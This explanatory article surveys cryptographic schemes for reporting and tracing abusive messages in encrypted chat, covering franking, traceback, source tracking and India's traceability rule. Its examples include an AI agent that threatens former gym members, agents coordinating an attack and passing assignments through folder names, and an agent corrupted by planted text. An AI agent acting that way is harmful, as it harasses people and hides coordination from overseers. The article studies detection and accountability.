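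When participants did report abuse, they wanted to share just enough for a fair decision. More than half chose to include the surrounding conversation, partly to show that they had behaved well. Others left it out when the abuse was obvious. Participants were willing to share more if moderators could not identify them, and nearly all wanted more control over what went into a report. Most trusted the company's moderators more than volunteers from their community, whom they might know personally.

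Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. The recruitment favoured people who care about privacy, most participants had experienced spam rather than harassment, and people may act differently when the abuse is real. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the ADL, an American anti-hate organisation, in which 47% of people who had experienced harassment did not report it. Earlier research suggests that many stay silent because they expect reporting to achieve nothing. Better cryptography would not solve this problem, since a moderator still has to read the messages and act on them.

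### What a valid report can leave out

Giving users more control over their reports makes it easier to mislead the moderator. Facebook's scheme verifies each message separately, so a dishonest reporter can leave out messages that would change the meaning of the rest.

*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) gives an example of a misleading report in which every message is genuine. Alice sends Bob two messages, the second about a loss, and Bob sends a reply meant for the first. If Alice reports only the second message and the reply, Bob seems to be mocking her. Exact times do not solve the problem, because Bob may have sent his reply before Alice's second message reached his phone.

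*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a paper on the design of reporting systems, described an open problem: how to report only selected messages while preserving the structure of the conversation. Namavari and Ristenpart offer a solution called transcript franking. The service keeps separate counts of the messages each participant has sent and received. Whenever a phone sends a message or confirms that one has arrived, the service updates the relevant count and issues a stamped receipt with the current values. A moderator can use the receipts in a report to work out what each person had received before writing each message, and how many messages are missing.

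With this method Dana could also report her own side of the conversation. Ordinary franking does not allow that, because the service cannot tell whether the text a sender reports is the text that the recipient's phone accepted. The confirmation from the recipient's phone lets the service check this. An earlier design by Chen and Fischlin relied on the participants' apps to report the order of messages, and Namavari and Ristenpart showed that a malicious app could report a false order. With their method, the service needs to store only four numbers per two-person conversation, and it can prove that the order is right even if both participants cheat.

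A moderator who sees a gap still has to decide what it means. Dana may have left out three messages about her health, or three in which she threatened the gym. This problem is likely to be worse with agents, because people can deliberately provoke them. Somebody who wanted the marketing firm's account closed could badger its agent until it wrote something abusive, and then report only the abuse. With ordinary franking, the moderator would see no sign that anything was missing from the report.

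Even a complete transcript proves only which account sent which words, to whom and when. It does not prove that the words are true or that the account's owner chose them. Dana's report would pass the same check if an intruder had stolen the firm's login or planted text had corrupted its agent. A valid stamp also does not show that the reporter is acting in good faith. Wang and colleagues mention groups that silence people by mass-reporting them, and such groups can do this with genuine messages that they dislike.

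### When nobody reports

Privacy advocates can accept franking mainly because it reveals nothing until a recipient decides to report a message. Kamara and colleagues compared five ways of detecting unwanted content in encrypted services and judged user reporting and metadata analysis the most likely to preserve users' privacy and security.

For the same reason, franking cannot expose two parties who both want to keep quiet, whether they are people planning a fraud or agents coordinating an attack, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. Mayer observes that users can also avoid the service's checks by encrypting their content themselves before they send it, or by moving to another service.

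An agent may also fail to report a message without meaning to hide anything. The marketing firm's agent can report an abusive message from another company's agent only if somebody has programmed it to recognise and report abuse, and if it has kept *r* and *s*. An operator that writes its own messaging software may not have provided for either.

The person harmed is often not the recipient. Suppose the firm had used two agents, one to pick former members who seemed easy to frighten and another to write to them. Dana could report the threats that the second agent sent her, but not the messages in which the first agent chose her as a target, because she never received them. Without either agent's help, somebody would have to examine conversations that no participant had reported to find those messages.

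## Can reports be verified when the sender is hidden or several services are involved?

Facebook's version of message franking relies on one company to identify the sender's account, carry the message and judge the report. Many conversations do not fit this pattern. Signal can hide the sender's account from its own servers, a message may pass from one company's service to another's, and users may want someone other than the company to judge their reports.

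Researchers have designed three protocols for verifying reports: one for hidden senders, one for cases involving several services, and one for reports that cover a whole conversation. They designed all three for messages between people and tested two on existing messaging services, but neither test involved AI agents. The mathematics deals only with accounts and keys, so it would work the same way if a program had written the message.

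### When the service cannot see the sender

Signal's "sealed sender" feature puts the sender's name inside the encrypted package. The server can read the delivery address but not the sender's name. If Member Care had used such a service, a Facebook-style stamp could confirm only that someone sent Dana a message.

Having the sender's app include the sender's name in the commitment does not solve the problem, as Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Asymmetric Message Franking*. Charlie can write Alice's name into his own message and send it to Bob, who then reports Alice. The service would have stamped the commitment without knowing that the name was false.

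A digital signature from Alice's key would prevent the fraud, but anyone could check it, so Alice would lose her deniability. Cryptographers have known a partial solution since 1996, the *designated-verifier signature*. It convinces only one chosen party, because it is easy to make forgeries that others can't tell from the real thing. But if the moderator is the chosen party, Dana's phone can't check the signature, so Member Care could attach an invalid one and Dana would find out only when the moderator rejected her report.

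Asymmetric message franking therefore also gives the recipient a proof that the moderator will accept the signature. The part meant for the moderator uses a fixed public number *g* and arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly compute *x* from *g*ˣ. The moderator keeps *x* secret and publishes *X* = *g*ˣ.

1. Member Care's app picks a random number *a* and computes *E* = *g*ᵃ and *J* = *X*ᵃ.
2. It attaches a proof of the statement "I know Member Care's secret key, or I know a number *u* for which *J* = *g*ᵘ." The proof does not reveal which half is true. The app mixes the message into the proof, so nobody can move the proof to a different message.
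3. After a report, the moderator checks the proof and also checks that *J* = *E*ˣ. An honest sender passes, because *X*ᵃ and *E*ˣ both equal *g*ˣᵃ. But then *u* would have to be *xa*, which only someone who knows *x* can work out. If the moderator has not made the signature itself, the first half of the statement must be true, and Member Care's key signed the message.

The check on *J* requires *x*. A forger can choose any *u*, set *J* = *g*ᵘ, and prove the second half of the statement without knowing anyone's secret key. Outsiders cannot tell this forgery from a real signature, so a leaked signature proves nothing to them. Another part of the signature, designed in a similar way around Dana's key, lets her phone verify that *J* is correct and reject the message if it is not.

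Tyagi and colleagues also consider what happens when keys leak. Police who seize Dana's phone and extract her secret key can run the check that was meant for her, but they still cannot be certain who wrote the message, because someone with that key could have forged the signature. The same holds if the moderator's key leaks, since anyone who has it can forge signatures that pass the moderator's check. However, the scheme cannot allow every kind of deniability, because if Dana could make a forgery that fooled the moderator, she could frame people.

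Scheffler and Mayer's (2023) survey, *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption*, calls this a subtle drawback of franking: users can no longer deny to the moderator that they sent a message, though they can still deny it to anyone who lacks the moderator's key. A dishonest moderator cannot read unreported messages, but it can fabricate evidence against any user. A court that relied on a report would therefore have to trust the moderator, just as it would have to trust Facebook about a stamp.

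The signature is less than 500 bytes and takes less than 10 milliseconds of computing. Tyagi and colleagues tested it on Twitter private messages, with a separate moderation service that used software to score the toxicity of reported messages. The computing time adds up for a service that handles billions of messages, though a person sending one would barely notice it. Eskandarian (2024), in *Abuse Reporting for Metadata-Hiding Communication Based on Secret Sharing*, objects that existing methods for hidden senders require either roughly ten times more computation or fundamental changes to how messaging systems work.

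### Hecate and its tokens

Issa, Alhaddad and Varia (2022), in *Hecate*, reduce the computation by doing some of the work before anyone writes a message.

1. The sender's app logs in to the moderator and collects a supply of tokens. Each token contains the account's identity, encrypted so that only the moderator can read it, along with a pair of keys for a single message and the moderator's signature.
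2. To send a message, the app signs it with the single-use key and encrypts the token and signature along with the message.
3. The messaging service cannot see who sent the package, but it adds a signed timestamp as the package passes through.
4. The recipient's phone checks that everything is in order before it shows the message.
5. If the recipient reports the message, the moderator confirms that it issued the token and decrypts the identity.

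The moderator knows which tokens it has issued, so it can trust a valid one. Boston University's *How is harmful content reported in end-to-end encrypted systems?* explains that a token is not evidence for anybody else, because the moderator creates the tokens and could have put any name in one and used it to sign any message. This possibility of forgery makes messages deniable to the public.

Hecate adds protection against stolen keys. Forward secrecy prevents a thief from using the keys against earlier messages, and backward secrecy restores security for later messages after the theft. Hecate also works for forwarded messages. A report identifies only the account that first sent the message, so the people who forwarded it stay anonymous.

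Issa and colleagues found Hecate faster than the 2019 scheme, and it needs fewer cryptographic operations, all of them standard. They timed each participant's work separately on a small rented cloud server and calculated the dollar cost of issuing tokens. In return for the greater speed, every sender has to take the extra step of dealing with the moderator in advance. This extra step is probably the sort of change to messaging systems that Eskandarian has in mind.

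The extra step also shows the moderator which accounts collect tokens and when, even if nobody reports a message. If an app fetched a token just before sending each message, the moderator and the messaging service could compare records and guess who sent which message. The published code lets the moderator issue tokens in batches, which would make guessing harder. Hecate's design assumes that the moderator and the service are separate organisations.

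The developers integrated Hecate into a command-line program for Signal. In their notes in the code repository, Ra1issa's *Hecate*, they call it a prototype and warn people not to trust it with sensitive data. They also tell testers to exchange two or three messages first, because sealed sender only works once the two accounts trust each other. In that setup, Signal's server would still see the sender's identity when a stranger such as Member Care sends the opening messages.

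A single moderator can identify the sender of any message that reaches it. This is most worrying for forwarded messages, since the person who reports one may not know who wrote it. A corrupt official who received a forwarded leak could ask a friendly moderator for the sender's name. *Committee Moderation on Encrypted Messaging Platforms* (Pattison and Hopper, 2023) extends Hecate so that a group of moderators must agree before anyone learns the sender's identity. This protects the sender from a single corrupt moderator, but not from a group that colludes or that a government can order to cooperate.

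### When a message crosses between services

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, passed in 2022, requires the largest messaging apps to let their users exchange end-to-end encrypted messages with people on other services. WhatsApp began offering this in November 2025. The Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano criticises WhatsApp's system because Meta built it around its own infrastructure and it left out Signal and Threema, the services most committed to privacy.

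Suppose Member Care sends a threat from WhatsApp to Dana, who uses a small messenger connected to it. WhatsApp can identify the account that sent the threat, but Dana is not its customer. Her own service can identify her, but it must rely on WhatsApp to identify the sender. If WhatsApp stamps the message with a secret key, Dana's service cannot check the stamp without that key. If Dana's service stamps the message, WhatsApp has to trust another company before it closes a customer's account. The companies could share a key, but then each could forge the other's stamps.

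*Interoperable Symmetric Message Franking* (Ortega Pérez, Ristenpart and Len, 2025) was the first paper to treat this problem formally. In its setting, each message passes through the sender's service and then the recipient's, and the recipient can choose which service to report it to. Dana might choose her own service because she trusts it, or WhatsApp because it can close the sender's account.

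Ordinary franking protects against dishonest users but assumes the service handles reports honestly. With two services, either may have a reason to cheat. WhatsApp might protect a profitable business customer by attaching evidence that Dana's service will later reject. Dana's service might help her frame somebody on WhatsApp, perhaps to embarrass a competitor. Ortega Pérez and colleagues therefore replace the two old guarantees, sender binding and receiver binding, with several more specific ones. Some cover reportability, which means an honest user can get a real message accepted, and others cover unforgeability, which means nobody can get a false one accepted. The definitions allow for one of the services misbehaving, and the researchers give a protocol that meets them using the same kind of fast, shared-key cryptography as Facebook's scheme.

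These guarantees do not cover two services that conspire with each other, nor do they ensure that a company acts on a report. WhatsApp could verify that Dana's report is authentic and still leave Member Care's account open. Each message also passes through both companies, so a dishonest one can record any routing information it sees. Ortega Pérez and colleagues discuss the privacy of users' identities as a separate goal, since a protocol can produce correct evidence and still reveal to one service more than it needs to know about the other's users.

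### When somebody else judges the reports

A messaging company has its own interests in a dispute between two customers, and some users may not want it to read their reports. *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports* (Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian, 2026) separates the company that carries messages from the organisation that judges them. Asymmetric franking and Hecate also allow this separation, but they are less efficient because they were designed to hide the sender from the service as well.

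In the simpler of Gregoire and colleagues' two settings, which has one outside moderator, their scheme requires no more work from the user's device than the franking already in use. The service's computers do somewhat more work, which they show is unavoidable. They name WhatsApp and Messenger as the services that use franking today. Kamara and colleagues reported in 2021 that WhatsApp did not, so it may have adopted the method since.

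In the more ambitious setting, the service vets several moderators and users choose one for the messages they send. A user might prefer a moderator who speaks their language or understands a particular community. Demand for this could be limited, since most participants in Wang and colleagues' interviews preferred the company's moderators to community volunteers, though a professional organisation might be more popular than volunteers.

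Choosing a moderator creates a new privacy risk. If a user chooses a moderator that specialises in harassment of gay teenagers, the service can learn something about the user from that choice alone. Gregoire and colleagues therefore treat users' choices as information to protect. They also extend deniability so that the intended moderator can verify who wrote a reported message, but the service and the other moderators get no proof of authorship. This issue does not arise in Facebook's scheme, because the service is the moderator.

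Vetting matters because a malicious sender could otherwise name an accomplice as moderator, and every report against Member Care would then go to a friend of the marketing firm. Users have to trust the service to admit only honest moderators, and trust the moderator who receives their report to keep the messages private. A moderator who leaks a reported message may not be able to prove that it is authentic, but people may believe and repeat it anyway. An outside moderator also depends on the service to enforce its decisions, because only the service can close an account.

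Gregoire and colleagues offer protocols for several moderators, with different trade-offs between security and performance. In many cases they run at least as fast as earlier schemes that support only one moderator, so performance is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A messaging company would first have to want outside moderators to judge its users, and someone would have to pay those moderators.

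### When one message is not enough

All these schemes prove messages one at a time, so a dishonest reporter can still leave some out. In an example from Namavari and Ristenpart, Alice sends Bob a message and then mentions a loss. Bob answers the first message, but Alice omits it from her report so that his answer looks like mockery of her loss. Their transcript franking, which they presented at the Asiacrypt conference in 2025, reveals such omissions with stamped receipts that count the messages each person has sent and received.

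The receipt for Bob's answer shows one message sent and two received if both of Alice's messages had arrived when he answered, or one sent and one received if only the ordinary message had. Alice can leave her first message out of the report, but she cannot change the counts on the messages she includes, so the moderator can see that Bob wrote his answer before the news of the loss reached his phone.

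The same counts reveal omissions. If Dana reports two threats, and the receipts number them as the fifth and ninth messages Member Care sent, the moderator knows three others came between them and can ask either side for them. If someone provoked the firm's agent and reported only its abuse, the firm could disclose the provocations, provided its software had kept the necessary records.

The result, which Namavari and Ristenpart call a causality graph, shows the moderator which messages had reached a person's phone before that person wrote, and therefore which ones could have influenced the reply. It does not show that anyone had read them. The gap between receiving a message and acting on it could matter even more for an agent that works through its messages in batches.

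Their main theorem says that users cannot falsify the record, even if one attacker controls both accounts. The attacker wins by producing a report that contradicts the service's record of events, or two reports that contradict each other. The probability of success is limited by

Adv(false transcript) ≤ Adv(forged stamp) + Adv(broken commitment).

"Adv" is an attacker's chance of success. If the stamps and commitments are sound, both terms on the right are negligible, so the chance of a false transcript is too.

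Namavari and Ristenpart also prove that the service has to certify when messages arrive. They describe two conversations in which the same messages are sent in the same order but received in different orders. A service that records only the sending has identical records for both. If an attacker picks one of the conversations at random, the moderator can only guess which it was, and will be wrong half the time.

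The receipts give Dana more control over what she reveals. She can include a message in a report but withhold the random value that opens its commitment. The moderator then sees that she wrote something between two threats, but not that it was about her illness. This is close to what Wang and colleagues' participants wanted, although a moderator who cannot read a message may be unable to judge whether it matters.

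Reporting one's own messages depends on the other side's software. Dana can prove what she wrote only if Member Care's app confirmed that it had received a valid message. An operator that writes its own software could leave out the confirmations, and then Dana could not prove that she had, say, explained three times that she owed nothing. Her phone could detect the missing confirmations and stop the conversation, but it could not prove to a moderator that Member Care was at fault. Namavari and Ristenpart leave that problem open.

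The method extends to groups, where the service keeps two counts for every member. Keeping even a few numbers per conversation is a burden for a company with billions of conversations on many servers, so Namavari and Ristenpart also describe a version in which users' phones store the counts. A dishonest user could then present an old receipt again, and the service would learn of this only if an honest user reported two contradictory receipts.

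In every version, users rely on the service to record the order of events. A dishonest service still cannot read unreported messages, but it can issue receipts for an order that never happened, and users could not prove it wrong. Checking the receipts also requires the service's secret key, which works when a company judges its own users' reports but not when an outside moderator does. Namavari and Ristenpart describe extending the approach to hidden senders and outside moderators as an open problem. To prove a whole conversation, Dana therefore still needs a single company that knows who is writing to whom.

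## Can a forwarded message be traced to its first sender without reading the rest?

Message franking identifies the account that sent a message to the person who reports it. If that account only forwarded the message, the forwarder may have believed it, and franking can't trace it back to the first sender.

Suppose the marketing firm's agent, writing as Member Care, sends two former gym members, Bea and Carl, a false warning that a rival gym is about to close and keep everyone's deposits. Bea forwards it to Ed, and Carl forwards it to Dana, who reports it. With franking, the service learns that Carl sent it to Dana, but not where Carl got it, because his phone encrypted the forwarded copy as a new message that looked to the service like any other he sent.

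Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart (2019) showed in *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* how a service could trace a forwarded message to its source without being able to read messages that nobody reports. They wanted to help services deal with misinformation that spreads through forwarding.

### How traceback works

The service keeps a table with a row for every message. Each row contains the sender, the recipient, and two values that the sender's app computed.

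1. Member Care's app picks a fresh key *k*₁ for its message *m* to Carl, and sends him the key inside the encrypted message. Because the message is new, the app also makes up a dummy key *k*₀.
2. The app gives the service a label, *L*₁ = F(*k*₁, *m*), and a pointer, *P*₁ = Enc(*k*₁, *k*₀). F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The pointer is simply *k*₀ encrypted with *k*₁.
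3. When Carl forwards the message to Dana, his app picks a new key *k*₂. It gives the service the label *L*₂ = F(*k*₂, *m*) and the pointer *P*₂ = Enc(*k*₂, *k*₁), which hides the key that came with Carl's own copy.
4. Dana reports the message by sending the service *m* and *k*₂. The service computes F(*k*₂, *m*), finds the row with that label, and sees that Carl sent her the message. It decrypts *P*₂ to get *k*₁, computes F(*k*₁, *m*), and finds the row for Member Care's message to Carl.
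5. It decrypts *P*₁ to get *k*₀. No row has the label F(*k*₀, *m*), so the chain began with Member Care.

Before Dana reports the message, the service has labels and pointers but no keys, so it cannot read a message or tell a forward from a new one. Dana cannot find out who wrote to Carl, because users hold only the keys. Her report lets the service decrypt only the rows on this chain.

To blame an innocent person for a different message, a liar would need another key and message that produce a label already in the table, and F makes that infeasible. Carl could send the warning as if it were a new message, but the trace would then stop at him and he would look like its author.

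### One path or the whole tree

Following the pointers back from Dana reveals Carl and Member Care, but not Bea and Ed, who are on another branch. Tyagi and colleagues call this path traceback. They also designed tree traceback, which adds forward pointers, so that services could warn everyone who had received a false message. Once the service has reached Member Care, it can follow every branch down.

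The methods expose different people when Dana reports the warning. The service knows that she has reported it in every case.

| Method | Other accounts that the report links to the warning |
|---|---|
| Message franking | Carl |
| Path traceback | Carl, Member Care |
| Tree traceback | Carl, Member Care, Bea, Ed |
| Source tracking | Member Care |

Scheffler and Mayer's *SoK* uses an example with the same structure and says the tree version would miss the equivalent of Bea's message to Ed. But Tyagi and colleagues describe that version as revealing the entire forwarding tree.

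Kamara and colleagues, who defend franking, object to tracing because it reveals messages between people who reported nothing. From Dana's report, the service learns what Member Care sent Carl, although neither chose to disclose it. The tree also includes Ed, who only received a message. This matters little if the message is a false warning about a gym, but if it is a banned pamphlet, the service has a list of its readers.

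Tree traceback also had a flaw that let users frame someone. In 2025, Wang, Xiang and colleagues showed in *Impact Tracing* that three accomplices could make an honest person appear to have received a harmful message. The honest person's phone rejects a message whose tracing data do not match it, but the service, which cannot check the data itself, has already stored them. A later trace can then lead to that person. The 2019 security proof did not cover this attack because its model treated a rejected message as one that had never arrived.

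As a remedy, Wang and colleagues have the service ask both sides for the key to a rejected message, check the tracing data and delete any that are false. This protects the honest user but requires the service to decrypt the rejected message.

### Naming only the first sender

A journalist who reports misinformation to the service may have received it from a confidential contact, and traceback would identify that contact on the way to the first sender. *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging* (Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh, 2021) proposed an alternative that reveals only the first sender. The scheme keeps the evidence on users' phones, so the service doesn't need a table.

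1. Member Care's app sends the encrypted message and gives the service a commitment *c* to its text.
2. The service encrypts Member Care's identity and the time with a key that only the service has. It signs the result together with *c* and passes this sealed record to Carl's phone, which can check the signature and the commitment but cannot read the identity.
3. When Carl forwards the message, his phone puts the sealed record inside the encrypted message to Dana, where the service cannot see it. His phone also gives the service a commitment to an empty message, so that the forward looks like a new message. New messages carry padding for the same reason.
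4. If Dana reports the message, her phone sends the text, the sealed record and the random value that opens *c*. The service checks them and decrypts the identity.

Peale and colleagues offer two variants, which differ in what recipients can link. In the "tree-linkable" variant, the sealed record stays the same each time someone forwards the message. If Carl also forwards the warning to a friend, who passes it on to Dana, her phone can tell that both copies come from one original, but not who sent it. Bea's copy has a different record because Member Care sent it to her separately. Peale and colleagues describe how an insider at the messaging company could exploit this by sending the same text separately to several people and waiting for a report. The insider could then tell from the reported record whose copy had been passed on.

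In the "tree-unlinkable" variant, the phone re-scrambles the record for each forward. It then proves to the service that the record still contains the same message and sender, without revealing either, and the service issues a new authentication code for the hidden values. Dana can no longer tell whether two identical messages have the same origin.

The choice of variant makes little difference to what the service can link. In both, it learns nothing about how unreported messages are forwarded. Once it has two reports, it can tell whether they concern the same original, because it can put a unique timestamp or number into each sealed record. Peale and colleagues warn that a service could abuse this feature to help outsiders confirm that a leaked message is authentic, which would destroy the message's deniability.

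Source tracking protects the journalist's contact only if the contact was forwarding somebody else's message. An employee who writes a confidential message about wrongdoing and sends it to a friend is its first sender, and a report from anyone who receives it later would reveal the employee's user account.

### Finding the accounts that spread it

Wang and colleagues object that source tracking misses everyone who amplified a rumour, and that an originator whose account is closed can easily open another. Traceback, they add, exposes people who received the message once and did nothing with it. Their alternative, impact tracing, is meant to name the few accounts that were central to spreading a message and hide everyone else among random names.

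This scheme requires a second organisation, separate from the messaging service, to run a "tag server". As in traceback, each message has its own key, and the tag server stores a tag that depends on the key and the text. But a forwarder's app creates the new key by encrypting the previous one with a secret it shares with the service, instead of picking a key at random. After a report, the service can therefore calculate the keys in both directions along the chain.

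1. After Dana's report, the service goes through all of Carl's contacts. For each one it calculates the tag that would exist if the warning had passed between that person and Carl.
2. It asks the tag server whether each tag exists. The tag server always answers yes if it does. If it does not, the tag server still answers yes with a small probability ψ, such as 1%.
3. The service does the same for the contacts of everyone it has found, until it finds nobody new.

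The resulting list includes everyone who received the warning, along with randomly added people who never saw it. Ed could plausibly say he was added at random.

Wang and colleagues use differential privacy, a standard way to measure how much a result can reveal about one person, to calculate how much cover this gives him. If *n* is the number of connections in a person's part of the forwarding tree, then

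Pr(result if the person took part) ≤ (1/ψ)ⁿ × Pr(result if the person did not).

When ψ is 1%, the factor is 100 for someone with one connection and a million for someone with three. The protection is meant to disappear quickly for people who spread the message, but a factor of 100 is already large for someone who only received it.

The service then estimates how likely each person on the list is to have taken part. It adjusts for people with many contacts, who attract more false answers, and takes into account that each real recipient should have only one real forwarder. It names the accounts that score above a threshold.

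Wang and colleagues simulated messages spreading through two real contact networks, one of 1,899 college students and one of 986 people at a research institution. They defined influence by repeatedly removing the least connected people from the true forwarding network until only a well-connected core remained. In the student network, the scheme found 82% to 99% of the core, depending on the noise level, and in most settings it identified fewer than 1% of the least influential people.

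However, the service also sees the long list. In a setting that Wang and colleagues highlight for its accuracy, as many as 80% of the less influential names could be genuine, with the rest being noise. That noise would do little to hinder an official willing to question everybody on the list. The service also has to keep a record of which users have ever exchanged messages, which could be useful for surveillance even if nobody ever reported anything.

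Influence is also an unreliable measure of blame. A teacher who forwards a false warning to forty worried parents in good faith may be central to its spread. An agent that wrote directly to 300 people, none of whom forwarded the message, would count as one of the least influential accounts, though any of the 300 could still report it with ordinary franking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the noise can cause misidentification and leave a scheme without this problem to future research.

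### Stopping the service from tracing innocent messages

In each of these designs, a recipient can trigger a trace by reporting a harmless message. Tyagi and colleagues warned that people might use tracing to silence socially valuable content. They suggested that a service could wait for a set number of reports, or trace only after moderators had judged the content, but left the details to future work. The 2025 paper on impact tracing also recommends requiring several reports.

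Requiring a minimum number of reports before tracing a message does not stop a dishonest service, which can create fake accounts to make the reports. Other researchers have restricted tracing to messages on a list of banned content, but whoever keeps the list could secretly add an innocent message. *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) combines both restrictions and adds a review by an outside moderator.

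The sender's app encrypts the sender's identity so that three organisations have to cooperate to read it. Suppose the regulator who keeps the list, the moderator and the messaging service have the secret keys *a*, *b* and *d*, and publish *A* = *g*ᵃ, *B* = *g*ᵇ and *D* = *g*ᵈ. To encrypt the identity *u*, the app picks a random number *r* and computes

(*g*ʳ, *u* · *A*ʳ · *B*ʳ · *D*ʳ).

The regulator can compute (*g*ʳ)ᵃ, which equals *A*ʳ, and divide the second value by it to remove one layer of encryption. Once the moderator and the service have done the same with their own keys, only *u* is left. The encrypted message contains the encrypted identity and a proof that the identity belongs to the real sender. The recipient's phone rejects any message without a valid proof.

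A trace then goes through four stages.

1. Each person who reports the message gives the service an encrypted report and one share of the key that opens it. The service can reconstruct the key only when enough different people, perhaps 20, have reported the same message. It can discard duplicate reports from one account without learning whose account it is.
2. The regulator can read the report only if the message is on its list. If so, it removes its lock.
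3. The moderator reads the message and judges whether it really is harmful, which guards against a regulator who has added innocent messages to the list. If it is harmful, the moderator removes the second lock. The moderator never sees the rest of the list, which may consist of images of child abuse.
4. The service removes the last lock and learns who first sent the message.

The regulator and the moderator each have to prove that they removed their lock correctly, so neither can substitute another person's identity.

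Wang and colleagues prove that this prevents abuse as long as one of four parties (the service, the regulator, the moderator and the recipients) is honest, even if the other three collude. Honest recipients are the weakest safeguard because fake accounts are a problem for any scheme that counts reports, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If one recipient passes an innocent message to a dishonest service, the service's fake accounts could supply the rest of the reports. A government that could give orders to the service, the regulator and the moderator might then be able to trace any message it liked.

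The guarantee also depends on an unusual definition of innocence. Wang and colleagues call a message innocent if it fails at least one of the three tests. If a regulator lists a leaked document and the moderator agrees that it is harmful, tracing the leaker does not count as abuse. In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues write that a technical solution is not enough and call for clear laws and independent oversight.

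Anyone who adopts the scheme also has to decide who generates users' secret keys. If the service does, it can forge messages in anyone's name, so users can plausibly deny what they wrote. If users generate their own keys, not even the service can frame them, but they lose that deniability.

These restrictions would make the scheme useless to Dana when Member Care threatens her directly, because nobody else received those messages and no regulator would have them on a list. Reports are counted together only if they concern copies of the same original message, so if an agent writes separately to each victim, the reports might never reach the minimum number.

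Branco, Green and colleagues (2025), in *How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, instead propose tracing only messages that people have forwarded many times in succession. If the chain of forwards is short, the first sender stays anonymous, even if the service is malicious. They prove that the tracing data cannot stay compact if one extra forward takes a message from guaranteed anonymity to guaranteed tracing. If those two thresholds are further apart, the data need not grow with the length of the chain, but the construction relies on strong cryptographic assumptions.

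### What tracing costs

The designs put the burden in different places. The researchers used different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Design | Service stores per message | Extra data to send and to receive | Time to trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traceback | 36 bytes | 64 and 48 bytes | about 90 microseconds per forward |
| Tree traceback | 104 bytes | 96 and 80 bytes | under 100 microseconds per message traced |
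| Source tracking, linkable | nothing | 256 and 320 bytes | 57 microseconds |
| Source tracking, unlinkable | nothing | 712 and 1,688 bytes | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Impact tracing | 6 bytes | 96 and 72 bytes | under 13 seconds for 4,000 connections |
| Abuse-resistant tracing | nothing until a report | 614 and 614 bytes | about 8 milliseconds for 20 reports, plus the moderator's review |

Storage is the main drawback of traceback. WhatsApp delivers around 100 billion messages a day. At that volume, path traceback would need 3.6 terabytes of new storage daily and tree traceback about 10. Any message might be reported later, so the service has to store data for all of them. Tyagi and colleagues suggest keeping only recent data, but then nobody could trace an older message. Impact tracing would need about 0.6 terabytes a day. With source tracking, each phone keeps about 130 bytes for each message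 its owner may want to report.

People would hardly notice the delay in any of these designs. Sending a message took 201 microseconds of computing time with linkable source tracking, compared with 175 without it. The unlinkable variant took 2.7 milliseconds. When Wang and colleagues added their abuse-resistant scheme to a Signal client, average delivery time rose from 78 to 80 milliseconds. But their scheme would require each phone to store an encrypted copy of the regulator's list, which takes up 320 megabytes for ten million banned messages.

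Traceback, source tracking and impact tracing all require the service to see who is writing to whom. Anonymous traceback, a 2022 design, extends path traceback to services with hidden senders by storing users' identities on an additional server. The abuse-resistant scheme also supports hidden senders. Although these schemes add only modest overhead, a 2022 survey of moderation schemes, also titled *SoK*, found that no end-to-end encrypted service used traceability at the time.

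### When the first sender is not the author

In all of these designs, the tracing data carries over only when someone uses the app's "forward" button. If Carl copies the warning and pastes it into a new message, Dana's report leads to Carl as the first sender, and Member Care no longer appears in the chain. The same happens if he retypes the warning, or finds it on a website and shares it with a friend.

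The researchers all acknowledge this limit. Peale and colleagues guarantee only that source tracking finds the first person to send the message that others then forwarded, who need not be the author. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues recommend that a service run impact tracing and source tracking together to learn both who introduced a message and who spread it. That still would not reveal where Carl got the text. In the 2026 paper, they call the problem inherent to tracing and do not try to solve it.

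The limit helps careful people more than careless ones. Someone who starts a rumour on purpose can post it where others will copy it, or send it from a disposable account, but a person who pastes it into a family chat has no reason to take precautions and may be recorded as its first sender. In *thinking about traceability* (2021), the cryptographer Matthew Green expressed "a very grave degree of skepticism" that an Indian plan to make services trace messages would catch any criminal who takes steps to avoid it. Copying would also defeat the 2025 scheme for viral messages, which Green helped design, because a pasted message starts again with no forwards.

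Agents make copying more common even when nobody is trying to hide. An assistant that reads an incoming message and passes on its contents through another tool has made a new message, and a trace would end at the assistant's account. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents passed on PHASEONE10841's assignments through folder names in a software store, which had no forward button. An agent can also reword a message for every recipient with very little effort. Each version would then have its own first sender, and tracing one would not lead to the others.

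## Should messaging services be required by law to trace senders?

Rule 4(2) of India's Information Technology Rules, issued in February 2021, requires the largest encrypted messaging services to be able to trace a message to its first sender. WhatsApp challenged the rule in court that May, and the case was still undecided in December 2026.

### What the Indian rule requires

The rule covers services that are mainly for messaging and have more than five million registered users in India. The Internet Society's *Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Environments* (2024), a brief by a non-profit that promotes an open internet, lists WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage as examples.

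A service that receives a valid order must identify the message's "first originator". A court or the senior home-affairs official who authorises interception under section 69 of the Information Technology Act can issue the order, so investigators do not always need a judge. The order must concern an offence against India's sovereignty, security, foreign relations or public order, incitement to such an offence, or a sexual offence involving rape, sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material. The sexual offences must carry at least five years in prison.

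Officials may not order a trace if a less intrusive method would work, and the service does not have to disclose the contents of any message. But if the first sender is abroad, the rule treats the first person to share the message inside India as its originator, even if that person only forwarded it. A service that refuses to comply risks losing its legal protection from liability for what its users send.

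The rule would probably not help Dana. A threat to tell her employer about a debt does not obviously fit the list of offences, and message franking can already identify the account that threatened her. Tracing is meant for messages that many people have forwarded. In India, false rumours spread this way have led to mob attacks, and the Internet Society, which opposes the rule, acknowledges that disinformation there has caused loss of life and property.

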